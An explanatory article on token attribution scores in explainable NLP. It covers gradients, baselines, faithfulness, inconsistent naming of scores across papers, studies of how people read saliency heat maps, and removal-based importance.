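# Importance, relevance and influence: what token attribution scores mean in explainable NLP

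## What a token attribution method computes

A token attribution method takes one output of a language model and gives each word, or piece of a word, in the input a number for its part in that output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) phrases the user's question as "which features mattered, and by how much?" For example, a developer may want to know why a classifier labeled a friendly review as a complaint, or whether an invented fact in a summary stems from the source document or from the model's own earlier sentences.

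In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) writes the result of a token attribution method for an input of n tokens as a list (a₁, …, aₙ), one real number per token. Readers usually see this list as a heat map, with high-scoring words in a strong colour. Papers call the numbers importance, relevance, influence, contribution or saliency scores; "attribution score" is a neutral name for all of these. Each score applies to one text and one model output, so the same word can score high in one sentence and near zero in another.

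### From text to numbers

Language models work on tokens, pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be as short as a character or as long as a word, and OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them* puts 100 tokens at about 75 English words. Common words tend to have their own token, while rarer ones tend to be split into several. In *The difference between tokens and words*, Cook (2025) shows that "trumpet" is a single token inside a sentence, while "flugelhorn" is split into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". A method that scores tokens therefore returns four numbers for "flugelhorn", and anyone who wants one number for the word has to decide how to combine them.

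The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Roughly, tokens that appear in similar contexts have embeddings that lie close together, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) explains. Each layer then mixes information between positions. By the last layer, the numbers at any one position depend on many words, so nobody can read a word's contribution to the output directly from the model.

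What comes out depends on the kind of model. A classifier returns a score for each class, say "positive" and "negative". A generative model returns a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns these logits into probabilities for the next token:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary

In an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), the model should give "Berlin" the highest probability as the next word, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" an even smaller one. Each step of generation is therefore a classification with a very large number of classes. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses this fact to apply methods for classifiers to generated text.

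### The target and the gradient

An attribution method explains a number, called the target. For a classifier, the target is usually the score of the predicted class. The choice of target matters even for a classifier, because a word that raises the "positive" score may lower the "negative" one.

Many methods start from the gradient of the target. If raising one coordinate of one token's embedding by 0.001, with everything else fixed, raises the target by 0.002, the slope in that coordinate is about 2. The gradient is the list of these slopes for all coordinates, in the limit of ever smaller changes. It describes the model's behavior at the given input, so it may be a poor guide to the effect of a large change, such as removing a whole word.

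An embedding has many coordinates, so each token has many slopes, which the method has to condense into one score. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes two common ways to do this. One takes the length of the vector of slopes, which is never negative. The other multiplies each slope by the embedding's value in that coordinate and adds up the products, which can give a negative score. In methods with signed scores, the sign usually shows whether the token supports the output (positive) or works against it (negative).

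### The baseline

Often people want to know what would have happened without a word. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this to the way people assign blame: whoever blames a cause has in mind, for comparison, a case where the cause is absent. The baseline is the reference input that stands for this absence. For pictures, a black image serves well enough. Text has no obvious counterpart, and researchers have tried quite different things:

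- A list of zeros in place of the embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend it for text, although no real text corresponds to it. Their reason is that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so that zero is the limit of unimportance.
- A special token that marks a gap. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) puts such a mask token in place of "green" in "He is a green hand".
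- The token that normally ends a text, repeated at every position under study, as in *DeltaTrace* (2026).
- Other real text. *XU-RS* (2026), which deals with medical exam questions, compares the prompt with questions from the training data.
- Any word at all. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) the position stays, but it could hold any token of the vocabulary.

One can also delete the word and let the text close up, which shifts everything after it.

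There is no consensus on which baseline is best. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings and chose zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* rejects zero and average values because they can put the model in a state unlike anything in its training data, so the output may change because the input is unusual rather than because a word is missing. A mask token raises the same problem if the model never had one in training. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, leave the choice to the user, who should ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" This seems right, but it means two people who choose different baselines can run the same method on the same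 sentence and get different scores without either making a mistake.

### Choosing the target and the unit in generated text

A classifier has one output to explain. A generative model produces its output token by token, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, shows what follows from this with a short prompt:

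*Translate to French: "The dog is black."*

Even with the same model, text and attribution method, token scores depend on which tokens may receive a score and which output is the target. Suppose a model translates an English prompt as "Le chien est noir," and the target is "noir." If every earlier token may receive a score, the scores concentrate on "Le chien est," because the start of a French sentence narrows down what can come next. If the French words stay in the context but only prompt tokens may receive scores, "black" scores highest. The target can also be the whole French sentence, with only the prompt scored.

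Reading scores for all earlier tokens as if they were about the prompt is a mistake that Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a developer investigating an invented fact in a summary may see most of the score on the summary's own preceding words and conclude that the source document played no part, although the scores don't measure whether it did. Nguyen ran one attribution method on 120 trivia-style questions. The model's own generated tokens received 29% of the total score (ignoring signs), the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the rest. When Nguyen restricted the scores to the prompt, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, where 1 means identical and about 0 means unrelated. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the percentages may differ for long texts.

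Even with the output token fixed, the target can still be the token's logit, its probability or the logarithm of its probability. Nguyen compared all three using Integrated Gradients, and the resulting rankings of prompt tokens correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. A probability and its logarithm can produce different rankings, even though they always rise and fall together, because Integrated Gradients adds up gradients at many points between the baseline and the real prompt, and the two targets give those points different weights.

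The target can also be a comparison between two possible outputs. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, asked why GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary method tends to highlight the last word, "from", which mostly explains why a verb in "-ing" follows. "Dog" stood out when the target was the difference between the scores of "barking" and "crying", and "stop" stood out when "walking" replaced "crying".

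For a whole answer, the usual target is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it, as in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025). The method keeps the original answer fixed and measures how likely it would be after a change to the prompt. This requires access to the model's probabilities. For models that a company provides with text output only, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, let the model answer the altered prompt and use the similarity between the new answer and the original as the target.

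An attribution method also has to divide the input into units. Scores for single tokens are hard to read in a prompt of several pages. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with paragraphs or sentences, then split the high-scoring ones into phrases and words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores sentences in the prompt with respect to chosen sentences in the answer. Sun also describes scores for pairs of tokens or longer spans, for use when two passages matter only together, such as a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence for it.

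### Faithful and plausible explanations

A heat map of a friendly review that colours the words of praise and leaves "the" and "of" pale would convince most people, but the model may have arrived at its output in some other way. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons that the model never used. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, add that such explanations can hide a model's reliance on race or gender.

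An explanation can help people without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the heat maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model works. People also cannot tell by inspection whether scores are faithful, because anyone who understood the model that well would not need the explanation.

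Researchers test attribution scores indirectly, commonly by removing the high-scoring words and checking whether the output changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a definition with two conditions: the scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input, within a stated tolerance, and the model's training must have covered that kind of change. The definition is useful because it requires evaluators to name the changes. It also shows a weakness of removal tests, which favour methods that estimate the effect of removing words. A method designed for another purpose can fail such a test even when it works as intended.

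### A three-word example

The difficulty does not go away when the model is simple enough to understand completely. Take a scorer for film reviews that responds to only three words, "superb", "brilliant" and "enjoyable". Let x1, x2 and x3 stand for them in that order, each 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. The score is

f = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.5·x3

and a review counts as positive when f is at least 1. The capped part is modelled on a small network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to show how two inputs can saturate an output.

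| Words in the review | f | Positive? |
|---|---|---|
| none of the three | 0 | no |
| only "enjoyable" | 0.5 | no |
| "superb", "brilliant" or both | 1 | yes |
| "superb", "brilliant" or both, and "enjoyable" | 1.5 | yes |

"Superb" and "brilliant" are redundant because either one alone adds the full point. "Enjoyable" adds a little regardless of what else is in the review. The target is f, the unit is the word, and the natural baseline is a review with none of the three words. The formula also works for fractions between 0 and 1, so f has a gradient.

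Now take a review with all three words, for which f = 1.5. One could say that "superb" or "brilliant" mattered most, because either can make a review positive and "enjoyable" cannot. One could also say "enjoyable", because removing it lowers the score, while removing just one of the other two does not. Someone who wants to divide the 1.5 points among the words has to decide how to split the share of the redundant pair. Someone who cares only about the label might not rank the words at all, and instead ask which of them could be part of a sufficient reason for it.

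All of these answers are sensible. The model is a single line, so nobody who gives one of them has misunderstood it. The answers differ because "mattered" can mean several things. This is much harder to notice with a real language model, where two methods may also disagree because one is inaccurate. When one paper reports a token's importance, another its relevance and another its influence, the three scores may not measure the same thing.

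## How papers name their scores and how readers take them

Attribution researchers have complained about their field's vocabulary for years. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) write in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that there is "no consensus on the definition of 'attribution'". Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024) write in *RankingSHAP* that papers are often vague about what makes one feature more important than another, and that few people have adopted the existing formal definitions. They say this is why people are confused when methods disagree, since the methods "implicitly use different notions of importance".

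Some papers use several words for the same quantity, which leads readers to look for differences that don't exist. Papers also use one word for several quantities. This is probably the worse problem, because readers who see a familiar term have little reason to check the formula behind it and don't notice that the quantities differ.

### Several words for one quantity

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, write that the attribution value of an input feature is "sometimes also called 'relevance' or 'contribution'". They also prove that some methods with different names produce the same scores. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, and its inventors call the amount that reaches each input its "relevance". Gradient × Input multiplies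 each input by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. A common version of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation gives exactly the same scores as Gradient × Input if the network's only nonlinear units are ReLUs, which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged.

The proof does not cover networks that multiply one internal signal by another, as attention layers in language models do. So for a modern language model, the two names may well refer to two different lists.

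In *Towards Rigorous Interpretation*, a talk on how to formalise feature attribution, Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue complain that "Many terms designate the same thing". Their slide lists eleven terms, among them "feature importance", "responsibility", "input relevance", "saliency map" and "prime implicant". But "prime implicant" means something different. It is a minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction, so a feature either belongs to one or does not. In the three-word example, "enjoyable" belongs to no prime implicant, yet it is the only word whose removal from the review with all three words lowers the score. Treating "prime implicant" and "feature importance" as synonyms therefore leads to opposite conclusions about "enjoyable".

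Even a single paper can use several terms for the same score. *VISTA* (Ahmed, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2026) calls its score "importance", "contribution" and "influence", and calls the heat maps drawn from it "relevance maps". The score is computed from GloVe, a fixed table of word embeddings with 50 numbers each. The method adds up the embeddings of all the words in a prompt, removes one word, and measures how much the total changes in direction and in length. It then multiplies these two results by a third, which compares the word's embedding with the total coordinate by coordinate. In the paper's worked example, "The AI system processes natural language effectively", "AI" scores 10.60 and "The" scores 0.0018.

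At one point Ahmed and colleagues write of a word's influence on the "embedding structure", which is a fair description of the calculation. In their abstract, they promise "token-level contributions to model predictions", but the score does not use any model's prediction. It would be the same for every language model that received the prompt, and shuffling the words would not change it, since a sum does not depend on order. In the three-word example, the method would give the same scores whatever the formula for f.

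In other papers, switching between terms does little harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write "influence" in the abstract and "effect" and "importance" later on, but readers can understand all three words because they also explain that altering an important part of the input will significantly change the output.

### One word for several quantities

Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer three ways to compute their scores, so the same part of a prompt can get more than one score. Leave-one-out removes one part of the prompt at a time and records the drop in the target. C-LIME removes one or a few parts at a time and fits a linear formula to the results, with one coefficient per part. L-SHAP is a variant of the Shapley value that needs less computation. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that averages what a part adds to many different combinations of the others.

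For a review containing all three words from the small example, leave-one-out gives "superb" 0, "brilliant" 0 and "enjoyable" 0.5. A linear formula fitted to every removal of one or two words, all weighted equally, gives the three words the same score. Only the linear fit accounts for what happens when "superb" and "brilliant" are removed together. Both sets of scores are "importance" as Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the word.

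Surveys of the field do the same thing on a larger scale. Sun calls each token's score its "estimated importance" and lists five families of methods that estimate it: removing or replacing tokens, gradients, simple models fitted to the original, Shapley values, and attention weights. The word "estimated" suggests that all five estimate one underlying quantity with varying accuracy, but there is no formula for that quantity. *Noiser* (2025) formally defines an attribution method as giving scores where a higher score "indicates greater importance", but it doesn't define importance any further. Readers can use this definition to rank tokens, but not to judge whether the ranking is right.

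The missing definition matters when readers need more than a list of the top few features. Heuss and colleagues imagine two models that rank job applicants. One favours or rejects graduates of particular universities outright. The other uses the university only to put grades from different institutions on a common scale. For both models, a list of the most important features would probably name the university and whether the applicant meets the minimum requirements. To find the biased model, an auditor has to know which of these features counts for more, and by how much.

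Heuss and colleagues define a feature's importance as the average change in the target when the feature is added to a set of other features, taken over all possible sets. This average is a Shapley value. They use "importance" only for the exact average and "attribution" for the approximations that practical methods compute. The distinction is useful because it lets readers measure how wrong an attribution score is by comparing it with the exact value.

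The meaning of a Shapley value also depends on the payoff being divided among the features, so readers cannot interpret a score from the name alone. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the Shapley value to find the tokens in a source text that support a given token in a model's answer. It stores each source token with a numerical summary of the words before it. To explain a token in the answer, it finds the stored entries with the most similar preceding words and predicts the next token by a vote among them. The payoff is 1 if the prediction matches the token in the answer and 0 if it does not.

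Xiao and colleagues' formulas imply that a source token can have a positive score only if it is identical to the token in the answer. If the answer contains a year, only occurrences of that year in the source can score above zero, not the words that explain what happened then. This suits someone who wants a citation for a number or a name. The score measures how much a token helps a separate voting procedure. But Xiao and colleagues call it both "importance" and "contribution", and a reader who knows the Shapley value from Heuss and colleagues might expect it to show what changes the language model's output.

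"Relevance" also has several meanings. In Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, it is a portion of the output score. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the "relevant" input tokens are those that affect the output relative to an absence marker that the model saw in training. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) run several attribution methods on a sentence, take the k highest-scoring tokens from each, and define a token's relevance as the share of methods that select it. If four of six methods put "superb" in their top three, its relevance is 0.67.

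This definition is clear and suits their purpose of comparing methods. But it makes a token's relevance depend on the group of methods used, so adding a seventh method can change the relevance even if the model and the sentence stay the same. Kamp and colleagues even compute relevance without a model, as the share of three human annotators who marked a word.

The word "influence" also varies in meaning. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) uses gradients to define a token's "marginal influence". It measures how strongly the model's outputs at that position and all later ones respond to a tiny change in the token's embedding, adds up these responses, and divides by the total for the document so that all the scores sum to 1. The scores cover outputs across the whole document rather than a single target. In *Learning to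 Attribute with Attention* (2025), however, the gradient "approximates the token's influence", so influence must be something other than the gradient.

Giving each quantity its own name and formula also lets researchers test how the quantities relate. Maiorca and colleagues compared their influence scores with the attention each token receives in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. After they controlled for token position, the rank correlation averaged 0.635 over 85 documents, so the two are clearly related but far from identical. Researchers who use "influence" loosely for attention weights assume this relation instead of measuring it.

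Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply "influence" even more widely, to input features, training examples and parts of the model. They complain of a "fragmented landscape of methods and terminology" and argue that the three fields use much the same techniques: perturbations, gradients and linear approximations. This is a good argument for sharing methods across fields, but the scores are not interchangeable, because the influence of a word in the prompt and the influence of a document in the training data are different quantities.

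"Contribution" may be the loosest term of all. Zhou and colleagues found that research on saliency maps, which are heat maps for images, variously defines it as sensitivity, relevance, local influence, Shapley values and filter activations (the responses of units inside the network). Two of these five definitions rely on "relevance" and "influence", which are no clearer than "contribution".

Ancona and colleagues use a simple formula to show how much the choice can matter. Suppose that two investments, x₁ and x₂, will produce a total capital of 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂ in ten years. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money adds more to the total if it goes into x₂. But if someone has put 100,000 into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, the first provides 105,000 of the final capital and the second 10,000. Which investment "contributes most" depends on whether the investor wants to know where to put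 the next unit or where the final capital came from.

### Ten papers side by side

The table collects the usage of ten papers, six of them from 2025 or 2026.

| Paper | Word for the score | Quantity computed | Definition stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancona and colleagues | "attribution", "relevance", "contribution" | Several scores based on slopes, and the effect of setting one input to zero | A formula for each method, none for the general word |
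| Zhou and colleagues | "contribution", "importance" | Five different quantities in the work they review | No, but they state conditions that any score should meet |
| Kamp and colleagues | "relevance" | Share of methods that put the token in their top k | Yes, a formula |
| Heuss and colleagues | "importance" | Average change in the target when a feature joins a set of others | Yes, a formula |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | "influence", "importance", "effect" | Removal effect, coefficient of a linear fit, or a variant of the Shapley value | A formula for each method, a general meaning in words |
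| Xiao and colleagues | "importance", "contribution" | Shapley value for a vote among similar passages | Yes, a formula |
| Zhang and colleagues | "influence" | Many quantities, for input features, training examples and model parts | A general description only |
| Ahmed and colleagues | "importance", "relevance", "contribution", "influence" | Change in a sum of word vectors when a word drops out | Partly: one of three components has no fixed formula |
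| Maiorca and colleagues | "influence" | Size of the slopes of all outputs, as a share of the document's total | Yes, a formula |
| Sun | "importance" | Whatever any of five families of methods computes | No formula for the general word |

Nobody seems to have counted systematically how often papers use each word or how many papers define it. Critics of the terminology rely on examples, and so does the table. Its sample is small and was chosen to show different uses, so it is not evidence of which use is most common or whether the wording has become more careful over time.

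Four of the ten papers tie their main word to a single formula, and no two of these formulas measure the same thing. Some of the other six have a good reason not to, since a survey needs a general word for the output of dozens of methods, and "importance" is as good as any. Problems start when someone applies a survey's general word to the output of one method and draws conclusions that only another method could support.

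Some attributions are wrong under any definition. Zhou and colleagues point out that two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, define attribution differently, but that both would be wrong if they highlighted a feature the model ignores. A missing definition therefore mainly affects the harder cases, where the model uses several features and the dispute is about which of them matters more.

### How lay readers take a highlighted word

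According to Zhou and colleagues, attribution methods describe mathematical properties of a model, which people then connect with ideas such as "feature importance". This connection needs justification. Researchers can at least look up the formula, but most people who see a heat map have only the colours and perhaps the word "important" to go on.

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people interpret the colours in these explanations. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with each word on a red background of varying strength. The participants believed they were looking at explanations from a sentiment model. For one word in each sentence, they rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it had been to the model, which produced 7,500 ratings.

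The strength of the colours was set at random for each participant, so it had no connection with the meaning or length of a word. If long words still get higher ratings than short ones with the same colour, the difference must come from the reader. Because the colours were random, the main experiment did not test any attribution method, but any such bias would also affect how people read a perfectly faithful score.

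Schuff and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that explains the ratings through a separate curve for each property of the word or sentence. The model allows for people who give high ratings throughout. Six properties had a statistically significant effect:

| Property | F value | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the word's colour | 728.9 | Stronger colour, higher rating |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | 4.4 | Lower rank, lower rating |
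| Length of the word | 4.2 | Ratings rise up to about eight characters, then fall |
| Position in the series of 150 sentences | 2.1 | Later sentences, higher ratings |
| Length of the sentence | 1.8 | Longer sentence, lower rating |
| Sentiment of the word | 1.6 | Strongly positive or negative word, higher rating |

An F value measures how clearly an effect stands out from random variation, not how many points it moves a rating. The curves can't be read directly as points from 1 to 7 either, because they use the statistical model's internal scale. Colour had by far the largest effect, so people mostly did respond to what the heat map showed. The other effects are real but much smaller, and they would matter most when two words have similar colours.

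Some of the effects probably come from the display. A long word has a larger red area than a short one, which may make it look more important. The effect of rank suggests that people compare the words of a sentence with one another and have no fixed idea of what a given shade means. One participant gave "Best" in "Best Electrician in Florence" a 2 because the other words were a deeper red, so the same word with the same score could get a higher rating if the words around it were paler.

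The effect of sentiment has more to do with the word "important". Participants seem to have confused what mattered to the model with what would have mattered to them. One rated a red full stop at 3, unsure why a full stop should be important. That is a sensible doubt about language, but the question was about the model, and models sometimes rely on punctuation. Heat maps are supposed to reveal such surprises. If readers discount the surprising scores and accept the expected ones, they will conclude that the model reasons as they do.

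Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model. Colour, word length, sentence length and position in the series again had an effect. This time rank had no effect, but capital letters, grammatical role and the word's place in the sentence did. In a further experiment, 60 people saw scores from a real method, Integrated Gradients, on English reviews. Word length, rank and word frequency had an effect, but sentence length and position in the series did not. Word length is the only distortion that appeared in all three experiments, so it has the strongest evidence. The others may depend on the language, the task or the people.

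The last experiment also compared the usual heat map with two alternatives. One replaced the coloured background with a bar above each word, which almost completely removed the effect of word length. Bars have the same width for every word, so this result supports the idea that the coloured area caused the effect. The bars did not remove the effect of rank, although Schuff and colleagues had expected them to because a bar has a visible top and bottom. The other alternative kept the colours but adjusted them in advance to cancel the predicted errors. This removed the drift over the series of sentences, but word length now distorted the ratings in a different way.

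The experiments don't show whether Integrated Gradients is a good method, because its scores served as a source of realistic colours and nobody checked them against the model. Nobody told the participants what "important" meant either, so each had to decide. The question was the same throughout, so we don't know whether a more exact one, such as how much the output would change without the word, would have led to more consistent answers.

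### Neighbouring words

Readers take in a phrase such as "New York" as one piece of information. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked whether the colour of "New" changes how important "York" seems. They used the same question and 1-to-7 scale, this time with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and a supposed fact-checking model. They analysed answers from 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, a method that approximates Shapley values. To identify phrases, they combined grammatical structure with a measure of how often two words occur together.

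With random colours, neighbours had two opposite effects. When the left neighbour belonged to the same phrase and the rated word had a medium colour, the rating moved towards the neighbour's colour, so a bright "New" made "York" seem more important. Jacovi and colleagues call this assimilation. When the neighbour did not belong to the same phrase, the rating moved away from its colour, so a bright neighbour made the word seem less important. They call this contrast. Both terms come from psychology, where similar effects occur when people judge one thing just after seeing another.

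These effects are weak compared with that of the word's own colour, which had an F value of 580.9. The F value for left neighbours was 1.50 outside a phrase (p = 0.002) and 0.51 within one (p = 0.038). For right neighbours it was 0.47 outside a phrase (p = 0.049), and right neighbours within a phrase had no detectable effect.

With SHAP scores the pattern reversed, and only right neighbours within a phrase had a significant effect (F = 1.09, p = 0.01). Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other, whereas random scores do not. They may be right, but the evidence for any particular direction is weak, because two p-values were just below 0.05 and the pattern differed between experiments. The results are better evidence that neighbours can affect ratings at all, and Jacovi and colleagues themselves describe the study as a "proof of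 existence" for one common setting. The evidence for an effect of word length is stronger, since it affected the ratings in both experiments and in the earlier study.

If readers do merge the colours of a phrase into one impression, the type of score matters. Some methods divide the output among the tokens, so adding two words' scores makes sense. Removal effects do not add up like this. If removing either "superb" or "brilliant" alone leaves the output unchanged, both words score 0. A reader who merges their colours will conclude that the pair has no effect, but removing both words lowers the output from 1.5 to 0.5.

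## Importance as sensitivity and as the effect of removing a token

The simplest formulas for importance compare a model's output before and after a change to one token. The result is the token's sensitivity if the change is tiny, and its removal effect if the change removes the token. For a review containing all three words from the small example, both measures give 0 for "superb", 0 for "brilliant" and 0.5 for "enjoyable". In other cases, they can rank the same words in opposite orders.

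### Sensitivity

Bastings and Filippova measure how sensitive a model is to a token by the length, or norm, of the token's vector of slopes:

sensitivity of token i = √(sum of the squared slopes of f in all coordinates of token i's embedding)

If an embedding had only two coordinates, with slopes 3 and 4, the sensitivity would be 5, which is how fast the target rises when the embedding moves in the direction that increases it fastest. That direction may not lead to any word, since a small step away from the embedding of "superb" usually ends at a point that isn't the embedding of any word.

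Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity from saliency, which they define as "the marginal effect of each input word on the prediction". They take the distinction from later work by Ancona and others. For example, a review that contains only "enjoyable" scores 0.5, and the slopes for "superb", "brilliant" and "enjoyable" are 1, 1 and 0.5. The scorer is most sensitive to "superb" and "brilliant", although neither word is in the review or contributed to its score. The gradient × input method multiplies each slope by the input's value, which gives 0, 0 and 0.5.

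The same reversal occurs in Ancona and colleagues' example of two investments, where the second has the larger slope but the first has the larger product of slope and amount. They call the slopes a local attribution and the products a global one. Local attributions suit someone who wants to know how to change the input to get a different output, for example to fool a classifier with a small alteration. Ancona and colleagues think that people who ask for an explanation usually want the global kind.

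Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* that the two quantities also have different units. Sensitivity is in units of output per unit of input, while a contribution is in units of output. For text, the unit of input is a distance between embeddings, which has no natural scale. If a developer doubled every embedding and halved the weights applied to them, the model would produce the same outputs, but all its sensitivities would be half as large. Comparing sensitivities between models therefore means little without adjusting for scale.

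Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate the difference with Y = sin(X₁) + cos(X₂) at X₁ = X₂ = 0. The slopes with respect to X₁ and X₂ are 1 and 0, so Y is sensitive only to X₁. But the first term is 0 and the second is 1, so they credit the whole output to X₂. They can do this because the formula has a separate term for each input. If removing an input means setting it to a baseline of 0, removing either one doesn't change Y, because both are already 0.

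The vocabulary is confusing here too. The original "saliency maps" for images show the absolute values of the slopes, so they show what Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) instead uses "sensitivity" to mean how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly.

### The removal effect

The removal effect compares two complete runs of the model:

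removal effect of token i = f(text) − f(text without token i)

Papers also call this removal method leave-one-out, occlusion, omission or erasure. Its score has a sign and is in the units of the target, such as a logit or a probability. A text of n tokens takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the original text and one with each token removed.

Ancona and colleagues show that when "absent" means zero, the removal effect equals the input's value times its average slope on the way from zero to that value, with all other inputs fixed. The slope at the actual input is therefore a good guide to the removal effect only if the slope stays about the same along the way. It changes in a review that contains only "superb", where the score is exactly at the cap. Raising x1 has no effect there, but lowering it reduces the score at a rate of 1, so removing the word lowers the score by the full point.

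Averaging the slope still gives 0 for the review that contains all three words. As x1 falls from 1 to 0, "brilliant" keeps the capped part at its maximum, so the slope is 0 throughout. A removal effect of 0 therefore shows that the rest of the text could make up for the missing word, not that the model ignored it.

Ancona and colleagues found that scores for images depend strongly on how much of the picture one covers at a time. When they hid parts of a photo behind grey squares, the heat map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. They also proved that none of the methods they studied can give scores that add up correctly for every possible set of removed features, unless the model behaves linearly, because there are far more sets than scores. Twenty words have over a million subsets but only twenty scores.

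Yeh and colleagues use this to compare methods. They choose a kind of change to the input, use the scores to predict how the output will change, and average the squared errors. For very small changes to one feature at a time, the gradient gives the best predictions. If each change sets one feature to zero, the best scores correspond to removal effects. If each change removes a random group of features, with certain probabilities for groups of each size, the best scores correspond to Shapley values. The best method therefore depends on the kind of change, and Yeh and colleagues conclude that local and global scores "should be compared separately".

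### Erasure in 2016

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used removal to study sentiment classifiers that were current at the time. They defined the "importance" of a word as the relative change in the model's loss when they erased it. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label:

importance = average of (loss without the word − loss with the word) / loss with the word

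(The printed formula has the opposite sign, which doesn't fit the scores in the paper.) The average covers all test sentences that contain the word, so the score describes the word across a dataset, not a token in one text.

Because the score is divided by the original loss, the same absolute change in loss can produce very different scores. If erasing a word raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.11, its score is 10, but if it raises the loss from 1 to 1.1, the score is 0.1. "Masterpiece" scored 104 in a network that reads sentences in both directions, 32 in a similar network that reads in one direction, and 3.3 in a simpler one. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to the more advanced networks' ability to control the flow of information. Some of the gap may also come from the division, because a network that is more confident in the correct label has a smaller loss to divide by.

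Using the correct label as the target also affects what a negative score means. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive sentence, "bonehead" scored −0.82, so erasing it removed 82% of the loss. This means the word had pushed the model away from the correct label. If the target had been the model's predicted label, a negative score would only have meant that the word counted against that label, rightly or wrongly. Li and colleagues' choice is better for finding errors, but it requires knowing the correct label.

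Li and colleagues also erased single coordinates of the word embeddings. With GloVe embeddings, erasing coordinate 31 had by far the largest effect on almost every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, coordinate 26 became dominant. When they removed both and retrained, accuracy did not fall. A large removal effect therefore shows that a particular trained network relies on part of its input, but another network trained on the same data may do as well without that part.

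Li and colleagues dealt with words that matter only together by training a second system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. For the review with all three words, that set is "superb" and "brilliant", the two words that each have an effect of 0 when removed alone.

### What it means to remove a token

So far, "without the token" has had an obvious meaning, because the three-word scorer only registers whether a word is present. A real language model needs some input in its place. Each of the common substitutes corresponds to a different question:

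| What replaces the token | How would the target change if ... |
|---|---|
| A zero vector | this position held an empty embedding? |
| A mask token | the text showed that there was a word here, but not which one? |
| Nothing, and the text closes up | the writer had left the word out? |
| The same token, with attention to it blocked | no other position could use this one? |
| A likely word | the writer had chosen another word that fits? |
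| An average over the vocabulary | the word were unknown? |

Deleting "not" from "The film is not bad" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. Replacing "not" with a mask token leaves a gap that could stand for "not" or "very". Deletion therefore shows more about what the negation does.

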